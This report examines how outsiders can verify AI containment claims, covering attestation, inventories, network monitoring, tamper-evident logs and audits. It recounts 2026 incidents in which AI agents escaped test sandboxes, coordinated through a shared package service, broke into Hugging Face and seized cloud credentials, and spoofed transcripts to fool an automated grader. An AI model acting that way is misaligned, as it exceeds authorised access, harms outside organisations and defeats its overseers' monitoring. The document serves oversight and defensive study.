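The published software has helped outsiders find at least one serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026), by the security company Sentry, described a fault in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and send some of the server's operating data to a computer they controlled. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies the finder as Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj.

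Selmanaj found the flaw using Apple's research environment. The published source code showed that one of the steps meant to validate the configuration contained no code. An outsider would have had much more trouble finding this without the published material. But users could not have detected the flaw from the attestation, because a server with the flaw would have matched the public log.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new AI features would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google holds the machines and Apple controls the software, which divides the roles among more companies. Google Cloud says that the two companies developed the software on the host machines together and that it is open source.

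Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can forge attestations for Intel's TDX. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. For any component that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on technology from at least two independent vendors. This should make forgery harder if something ties both attestations to the same machine.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first requests sent to Google's servers may have lacked some of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, and the companies haven't disclosed how much capacity Google provides or in which regions. Apple promised an updated security guide for later in the year.

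### When the operator needs nothing from outsiders

Apple's design works because the user has something that the service needs. Customers of the invented service are in a similar position because they own the source code that the agents work on. Their software could encrypt the code so that only an attested sandbox could read it. If an engineer then moved a batch of jobs to an ordinary server during an outage, the jobs wouldn't run.

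The operator couldn't copy Apple's design exactly, because Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and a coding service has to run new code. Customers would therefore depend on the attested sandbox and policy to contain that code. Each customer would also need checking software that they, or someone they trust, could inspect.

None of this would reveal anything about jobs that don't use customers' data. For example, the operator might run its own agents to maintain its website or test a new model. Customers send no data for those jobs, so their software can't refuse to send it. The same applies to an AI laboratory that trains and tests its own models on its own data. These uses may need containment most, since a laboratory usually tests a model before adding all the safeguards.

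Other outsiders can sometimes withhold a service the operator needs. If the invented operator rents its AI model from another company, that company could refuse requests from any machine without proof that it is running the published sandbox. Whoever runs an independent package mirror could do the same. A large laboratory with its own models, data, chips and package service may not depend on any outsider in this way, so a reviewer would need evidence that doesn't rely on the laboratory's software needing outside approval.

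### Reviewing the wrong system, or the right one too early

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company after examining only part of it. The error is especially easy to make when the company chooses the part, because it will probably choose the system that behaves best. People could make this error with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is unusually open to checking, but that openness is not evidence about Apple's other cloud services.

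At the invented service, the system that customers use would probably be the best controlled. The operator might run the same agents under looser rules on its test servers, in its internal tools and on any machines it rents from contractors. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's internal use of AI as well as its products, since a model can do harm without being released to the public.

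A configuration may also change after the review, as it did when Anthropic moved part of Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them changes. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with new reviews after major events and continuous monitoring of settings.

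For the invented operator, an auditor might declare the finding valid only while the sandbox program's version, the policy's hash and the list of servers stay the same. Attestation could reveal a change to the first two almost immediately, but it would not reveal a new server that the operator had left off the list. The condition on the server list is therefore the most likely to fail unnoticed.

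### Test environments that were not isolated

In July and August 2026, three AI laboratories disclosed that models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been isolated. All three cases involved Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers.

Anthropic began checking its old tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions in those tests said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the access.

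OpenAI (2026) learned of a similar case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access, and one of them attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. OpenAI emphasises that a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the model didn't need a sophisticated escape.

Meta's case followed in August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* reports that a configuration error gave the model internet access in a sandbox designed to keep it offline. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the error to Irregular and argues that the incidents at the three companies show an urgent need for federal oversight.

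If a reviewer had asked each of the three laboratories in June whether its tests were isolated, all three might have sincerely said yes. Their answers would not have been independent evidence, because they all depended on the same contractor, Irregular. According to OpenAI, Irregular said that related incidents at other laboratories came from the same testing environment. Inspecting the laboratories' own servers would also have missed the problem.

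The isolation was also easy to check. Before each run, a tester could have tried to contact an outside address from every machine in the environment. A single successful connection would have shown that the environment was not isolated. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It attributes the open connection partly to a misconfiguration and partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A direct test would have caught either problem, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the settings.

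Irregular needed access to the laboratories' unreleased models, and the laboratories could have withheld it until Irregular demonstrated isolation, much as an iPhone withholds a request. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Written requirements would be less reliable than a test that the environment has to pass before each run.

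A fourth disclosure that summer had a different cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. The agents went beyond what AISI had authorised, but its *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them internet access to see what they could do in realistic conditions. A reviewer should therefore ask what the boundary was supposed to be before treating outside traffic as evidence that it failed.

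### How a search for incidents can miss one

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. These transcripts also came from tests with internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

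A search can miss an incident because the searchers overlook it in the records they examine, or because those records don't include it. The January incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs examined in the first search, so checking those runs more carefully wouldn't have helped. The wider search is much less likely to miss an incident for this reason. Finding the four known incidents again also served as a control, like a planted weakness in a containment test, although it was a fairly easy one because the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like.

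The second result is good evidence that similar incidents were rare or absent in the transcripts Anthropic searched. It can't cover runs that left no transcript. The same result would also be weaker evidence if it came from a company that wanted to hide something, since that company would choose which transcripts to search. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

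### Counting machines

Chips are easier to count than software because nobody can copy them. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute, mainly to guard against tampering during manufacture and delivery. The ledger also makes it harder to add or swap a machine unnoticed.

Apple's ledger needs to cover only the machines that users' devices might trust. The invented operator would need a ledger of every machine that could run its agents, including those outside the service. Nobody can tell from the ledger alone whether it is complete, so a reviewer would have to compare it with other people's records. Chip makers and dealers know what they sold to the operator, and cloud companies know what they rented to it. Invoices, insurance policies and electricity bills might also reveal a building that the operator hadn't mentioned.

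An inventory might give a reviewer reasonable confidence about where a company runs its largest AI models, but little about where it runs the code that those models write. The largest models need many specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. The code they write can run on almost any ordinary computer, and an engineer can rent one with a credit card in a few minutes.

Even a complete server inventory shows only where jobs could run. The hypothetical operator could list every server and still run some jobs on them without a sandbox.

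### Accounting for computing time

A reviewer can also compare the computing time available with the time that recorded jobs used. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to see certain private information, including how computing power is allocated.

Suppose the invented operator has 1,000 servers. In a 30-day month they provide 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 server-hours. If the records list 600,000 server-hours of sandboxed jobs and 105,000 of idle time and maintenance, 15,000 are unaccounted for. The operator would have to explain that gap, which is enough to run about 21 servers all month.

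The precision of the measurements limits what this method can detect. If they were accurate to within 1%, the reviewer couldn't reliably detect a discrepancy of less than 7,200 hours, which is equivalent to ten servers running all month. A single forgotten server would account for only 0.1% of the total, so it could go unnoticed. A secret project to train a large model would be much harder to hide because it would use a large share of the computing time.

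The figures also have to come from a source the operator can't edit. A dishonest operator could record an uncontained job as a contained one, or as idle time. An independent electricity meter could expose false idle time, since busy processors use more power, but it wouldn't show whether a busy processor was running a sandbox. To check that, an auditor could choose some recorded jobs at random and ask for the attestation that each sandbox produced when it started. If the operator had to publish a hash of each attestation as it was produced, it couldn't make up missing ones later.

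### Monitoring the network at the edge of the site

A monitor on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world can detect traffic from every machine that uses them, including machines that aren't on any list. An outsider should own the monitor or at least receive its data directly, because otherwise the data is just another of the operator's records.

Monitoring is most useful where there should be no traffic. In the isolated tests that Irregular ran, a single connection to the internet would have shown that something was wrong, even without being decrypted. Nobody reacted to such connections for months. The earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic did not find any of the incidents until July.

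AISI had a harder task because its agents were allowed to use the internet, so some outside traffic was normal. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. OpenAI reports that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. AISI was monitoring its own systems, so this doesn't show how well an outsider would do, but it suggests that the technique can find a problem while it is still happening.

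The invented service would be harder to monitor than either. Customers connect to it all day, its agents may exchange messages with a model supplier, and its package mirror may download software from the internet. Most of this traffic is encrypted. Monitoring would show that the mirror had contacted an outside host, but not which customer's job had caused the request or whether the request contained stolen data. The operator could make monitoring easier by giving the sandboxes a separate network connection, where any traffic to a host other than the mirror would stand out.

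An edge monitor can't detect a job that changes another customer's files on the same server, because no data leaves the building. It would also miss traffic that avoids the monitored cables, such as traffic through a mobile modem, and any activity at a second site. Inspectors can look for unmonitored connections, but only in buildings they know about.

### Inspecting a sample of servers

If a full inspection would take too long, an inspector can choose servers at random. Suppose *k* of the operator's *N* servers are running jobs outside the boundary, and the inspector examines *n* of them. When *k* is small compared with *N*, the chance of missing all the uncontained servers is approximately:

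(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If ten of 1,000 servers are uncontained, an inspector who examines 100 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine about 260, which would take 65 hours at 15 minutes per server. If only one server were uncontained, they would have to examine 950 for the same 95% chance, which would take almost 240 hours. Sampling can therefore show with fairly little work that the problem isn't widespread, but showing that every server is contained takes much more.

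The calculation assumes that the servers stay as they are during the inspection, but their software can change. An operator with an hour's warning could move uncontained jobs into sandboxes and move them out again afterwards. A reviewer could make this harder by requesting fresh attestations from all the listed servers at the same moment and repeating the request at unpredictable times. This would also free the inspectors to look for unlisted machines, which attestation can't find.

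### How close these methods are to use

Agreements between AI companies or between countries would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of AI development. A company that promised to delay a dangerous kind of training would have to show that it wasn't doing that training somewhere else. Large training projects are easier to detect than an agent on a rented server because they need so many chips and so much electricity.

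The techniques are at very different stages. Apple's design has been in public use since 2024, and network monitoring and random inspections don't require new technology. The invented service lacks an arrangement that gives outsiders continuing access to its sites, meters and purchase records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that leading AI companies soon pilot audits strong enough to rule out serious deception, and that companies, governments and philanthropists fund the research still needed for such audits.

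An operator can claim, without waiting for this research, that no job using a customer's code runs outside an attested sandbox. This narrower claim is easier to demonstrate than the claim that none of the operator's agents runs outside a sandbox, and it covers what most customers care about. It would be less useful to a regulator worried about what the operator's own agents might do to other people.

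For the invented claim, a design like Apple's could show customers that only attested sandboxes can read their code, if the hardware and the checking software are trustworthy. Inventories, accounting, network monitoring and inspections could make it hard to hide many uncontained jobs. They would not rule out uncontained jobs of the operator's own, and a single agent on an unlisted server could escape all four.

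## Using logs and outside traces to check what happened

A boundary can pass every test and inspection and still fail during a particular job, so a reviewer needs records of what happened during that job. Most of these records are logs that the operator writes, stores and can edit. Without further safeguards, they add detail to the operator's account but don't independently confirm it.

### When a log is evidence

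A log becomes useful evidence when neither the contained software nor the operator can rewrite it without being detected. The program that writes the log has to run where the contained software can't reach it. Airlock, for example, keeps its log in the enforcer's virtual machine, away from the agent. A hash also has to link each entry to the ones before it, and the operator has to give the latest hash to an independent party, such as one of the witnesses that sign transparency logs.

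Suppose the invented service logs three events from one job:

- *e*₁: the job starts under the published policy
- *e*₂: the job downloads a package from the mirror
- *e*₃: the job tries to contact another host, and the proxy blocks it

Starting from a fixed value *c*₀, the logging program computes a new hash for each entry:

*c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀, *e*₁)

*c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁, *e*₂)

*c*₃ = *H*(*c*₂, *e*₃)

The operator sends *c*₃ to a witness, which stores it with the date. The witness learns almost nothing from the hash, so the log can stay private until an auditor asks for it.

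Suppose an employee later edits *e*₂ to hide the name of a malicious package. When the auditor recalculates the hashes, *c*₂ and *c*₃ change, and *c*₃ no longer matches the witness's copy. Deleting *e*₂ or cutting *e*₃ off the end would also cause a mismatch. Without the witness's copy, the employee could recalculate every hash after the edit, and the auditor would find no inconsistency in the log. The employee could also edit an entry undetected before the operator lodges the hash, so an operator that lodges one hash a day leaves up to a day for tampering.

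The hashes can't reveal events that the logging program never recorded. If the job also sent data out through the mirror, and nothing logged the mirror's own requests, the three entries would still pass the auditor's check. The hashes also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. If a faulty proxy let the connection through but reported it as blocked, the chain would preserve the false *e*₃ as it would a true one. An operator can number the entries and add a new entry every minute to show that the logging program is still running. This would expose an interruption, but not an event that the program couldn't detect. A reviewer needs a second record from a different system to find such an event.

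### How OpenAI's isolation failed

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a containment claim can fail. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that were supposed to keep agents away from the internet and from one another. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the break-in and described "a highly isolated environment" whose only network access was to an internal service for installing software packages. In August, it added that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

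The timeline below combines dates from OpenAI, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access |
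| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service fails |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
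| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Fifty-four days after the agents first reached the internet, and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI raised the alarm that led to the discovery of the incident. The alarm was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not about Hugging Face. Responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

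The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service.

That service undid the isolation because it could reach the internet, which it needed to do to fetch packages, and agents in many separate sandboxes could reach it. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws and left messages in the service's shared storage. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

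As late as 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in that storage and used it to regain administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The invented operator's claim has the same weak point, since its fuller wording simply assumes that the package mirror works correctly.

### Warnings that nobody connected

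OpenAI had records of the problem well before July. The team mentioned earlier had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and responders had linked the 27 June alert to agents using the package service as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the flaw they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

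A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because the warnings could go unheeded without anyone altering the records. Reviewers who ask an operator for its logs should also ask who reads them and who can stop a job based on their contents.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make the system better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the system may work less well on the next incident.

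OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention the earlier failures in May. The company first revealed them in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) noted that it had not put the new information in a blog post or written report. The full written account followed on 26 August. For about two weeks after the first statement, a reviewer who relied on OpenAI's disclosures could not have known that the isolation had failed six weeks before the July tests.

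### Two statements about the agents' transcripts

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after OpenAI let staff from both organisations onto its premises on agreed terms. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results.

METR reports that agents had successfully spoofed parts of about 7% of these transcripts, making them show a different command or result from the real one. At least 96 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofing, and METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases. All the spoofing it found was small in scale and easy to spot. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

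The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. But the episode suggests that agents may tamper with a record if they expect it to affect how they are judged. Agents could have the same reason to fake transcripts that reviewers rely on.

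OpenAI's own report, published the same day, says that none of the tampering attempts the company observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This statement and METR's could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

One explanation is that the logs accurately recorded false results. METR found no case in which an agent changed a transcript entry after the system recorded it. The spoofed results were already false when they reached the transcript, like the faulty proxy's report of a blocked connection. If so, OpenAI's statement would be true only in a narrow sense, because nobody altered the logs but they could still have misled readers about what the agent had done.

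Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different records from the ones METR read. For example, the agents could also edit log files inside their sandboxes, and those edits didn't affect METR's transcripts. If the monitors use neither those log files nor transcripts like METR's, the spoofing may never have reached them. METR guesses, however, that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents solved their tasks, that model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received.

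The agents may also have had nobody to deceive, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the transcript check they feared, and the company's reasoning monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI's statement could therefore be true of this incident without showing that the logs would have been reliable if someone had been using them.

To settle the matter, an outsider would need:

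- the records that OpenAI's graders and monitors would use for the 96 spoofed runs
- a separate record of the commands that really ran, made outside the virtual machines the agents had taken over
- hashes of both sets of records, lodged with someone independent before the agents gained wider access on 19 July
- OpenAI's list of the tampering attempts it observed

The outsider could then compare the records at each spoofed command. OpenAI's statement would be true in the ordinary sense if the graders' and monitors' records showed what really happened, but only in the narrow sense if they showed the spoofed results. Hashes lodged at the time would rule out later changes to the records. If OpenAI didn't lodge any, lodging them now wouldn't rule out changes already made.

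### Checking one record against another

Genuine transcripts can still mislead if some are missing. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. To see how complete they were, METR took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of these. OpenAI later traced six.

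OpenAI then provided a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR took another random sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. With one message in the sample left untraced, the 95% upper bound on the untraceable share of all messages is a little under 5%, so the larger set probably included nearly all the agents that wrote on the board.

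The comparison exposed the gap in the first set because the message board was a separate record of the same events. A hash chain for each transcript would not have exposed it, because every transcript in the set could have been intact. The comparison also revealed smaller gaps, since two of the 100 messages came from periods missing from an agent's transcript because the agent's sandbox had been reset.

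The message board was also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, since it saw no successful attempt and they had little reason to, but it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board every evening, METR could have checked whether the messages from the days of the attack had changed since.

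On 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A log that is safe from an agent inside the sandbox may not be safe from one that has escaped, which is when a reviewer needs the log most. Sending hashes of the log to an outside party at short intervals limits the damage, because an escaped agent can't change the hashes already sent.

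There was also far too much material for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have caught them.

### What outsiders could see

Hugging Face discovered the attack from its own records. Its security system uses AI to look for unusual activity, and a combination of signals led staff to the intrusion. They then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the attacker had done. Hugging Face published its findings on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had no control over Hugging Face's records, so they are independent evidence even without a hash chain.

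However, they didn't initially identify the operator whose containment had failed. Identifying it required a comparison with OpenAI's records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. Until then, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI didn't know that the strange activity in its own systems was connected to it.

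The agents also left public traces, because they had used a public Hugging Face dataset to send commands to the machines they had taken over and to collect the results. HiddenLayer, a security company, later analysed material from publicly accessible repositories without any private data from the companies involved. It relied on Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog, which makes the package service, for its account of the incident. Outsiders could therefore study the traces, but they still depended on the companies to explain how the traces had got there.

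Other researchers looked for AI agents that nobody had reported. Willison describes a team that asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent might be able to write to. The model's answers included forums and early wikis, and the team used a script to investigate each kind. This approach doesn't need an operator's permission, but it can only find agents that leave traces where the researchers think to look.

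### Why silence is weak evidence

A single outside trace can refute a containment claim if the reviewer can link it to the contained software. An address in an outside site's logs may not be enough to make that link, because OpenAI's package service and some of its research jobs were allowed to contact the internet. Someone could also forge a trace, for example by posting wiki messages in the style of an AI agent.

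Finding no traces is much weaker evidence than finding them. As of 1 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had publicly reported an escape from OpenAI's sandboxes, although agents had first reached the internet five weeks earlier. Victims may not notice an intrusion, as with two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests, or may prefer not to publicise it. An agent may also leave its sandbox without doing anything an outsider would recognise as unusual.

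Operators could make a lack of outside traces somewhat more informative. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. An operator could apply this idea by giving each sandbox a different fake password that works only on an account run by an independent party. If anyone tried one, that party would know that something had got out, and from which sandbox. The operator couldn't suppress the alarm, but an agent that escaped without using the password wouldn't set it off.

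If the hypothetical operator gave its sandboxes their own network connection, it could also publish the internet addresses they used. The owner of any outside site that received a connection from one of those addresses would then know that the connection should not have happened, although a dishonest operator could route some traffic through other addresses.

For the invented claim, a tamper-evident log could show that nobody had changed the operator's records after the operator lodged their hashes. Another organisation's records could prove that a customer's code had contacted something other than the mirror. But a clean log and no outside reports would not show that the boundary had held, because the code could have done something that the operator didn't record and nobody else noticed.

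## Judging the report of an auditor who was given inside access

An auditor with inside access can compare the operator's server list with its invoices, read internal logs and ask an engineer what happened during an outage. Customers and the public can't do any of this, so they have to rely on the auditor's competence, access, independence and freedom to publish.

Inside access is still worth having. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo wants this kind of access for itself, but the argument clearly applies to containment, because nobody can find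 an unsandboxed job by testing the model that ran it.

### Questions to ask about any report

Suppose the invented operator publishes one sentence from an auditor: "We found no evidence that customers' code could leave its sandbox." The auditor may have interviewed two managers for an afternoon, or attacked the live service for two months. The sentence would be equally true in both cases, so a reader needs to ask:

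- Which claim did the auditor examine, and who chose the systems and dates?
- What did the auditor observe directly, and who selected the records?
- Did the auditor have enough skill and time to find a failure?
- What would the auditor lose by displeasing the company?
- What could the company remove from the report, and could the auditor say that it had?
- Which changes would make the findings out of date?

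If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, the reader should assume the less favourable answer, because auditors have good reason to report favourable ones. For example, an auditor who chose the sample at random would want to say so.

The auditor's skill is the hardest thing for an outsider to judge. A record of finding faults is better evidence of it than a list of qualifications. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn, with Redwood Research, also found new ones. A clean report on the invented service from the same people would mean more than one from a firm that had never found a fault.

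Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on regulators letting the company certify its own work. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest.

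### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR published the terms of its August 2026 investigation at OpenAI in unusual detail, so a reader can answer most of these questions. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back once to explain how it had assembled the data and again to provide a more complete set of transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the plan, the investigators would have had only its first, incomplete selection of transcripts.

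OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face and why, but a customer can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's sandboxes work now.

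The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. This is one reason the two accounts of the spoofed transcripts are so hard to reconcile. Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' findings.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators included marked paraphrases of some others. According to METR, the report discloses any other redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the redacted material, but they know roughly where it was removed.

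METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, a small amount compared with the $71 million in commitments it raised from February to August. Its dependence on companies for access probably matters more. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies. It was also aware that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, and it changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

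METR stands by its substantive conclusions. It says OpenAI was forthcoming, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, which METR considers an excellent precedent. This defence is reasonable, since there would have been no report if the company had been less cooperative. But readers can't tell which judgement calls METR's relationship with OpenAI affected, so they can probably rely more on the report's counts of agents and messages than on its tone.

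The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the AI companies, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from such work.

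The point about authority is hard to answer, and it applies to OpenAI too, because a company that can end an auditor's access has some power over the auditor even if it never uses it. The charge that METR can't be independent is less convincing, because METR does publish unwelcome findings, although outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

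In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It calls the August work an investigation, so a company that described that work as an audit of its own containment would be claiming more than METR did.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Audits at higher levels take longer and cost more because auditors check more claims directly.

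| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can address | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some inside information, with the company's statements taken largely at face value | Errors, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice |
| 2 | Mainly direct evidence about the whole company, assuming fair samples and no active deception | Errors across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
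| 3 | Fewer assumptions, with someone other than the company paying | Errors and deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The fewest assumptions, with short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | Errors and deception, with enough confidence to rule out any major deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. For that review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The answers and interviews were still statements by the company, although METR could question the people who made them.

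The August 2026 investigation is hard to place on the scale. Raw transcripts are better evidence than interviews, and METR tested whether its sample was complete, as a level 2 auditor should. But level 2 also requires a broad look at the company, which six days and a fixed scope did not allow.

The level of audit a containment claim needs depends on which part of the claim the reader doubts. A level 1 audit could help show that the boundary holds as designed, especially if the auditor publishes tests that others can repeat on a copy. Showing that the operator's servers run that boundary requires a level 2 audit, because the auditor has to examine the servers' configurations and attestations directly.

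The claim that every job runs inside the boundary is harder to establish. Level 2 is enough for a customer who worries about forgotten servers. A customer who thinks the operator might lie needs at least level 3, and level 4 to rule out a major deception.

Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for companies that develop the most advanced models, but the invented operator may only rent one. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. Containment is a partial exception, because an auditor can test a boundary against hostile code without knowing much about the model.

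### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

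METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's programme involves more organisations, but each has a narrower task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on Apollo's announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

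| Assessor | Subject | Notable term | Does it cover containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto over publication | It could, but the terms don't mention it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Only the model's attempts, not the strength of the boundary |
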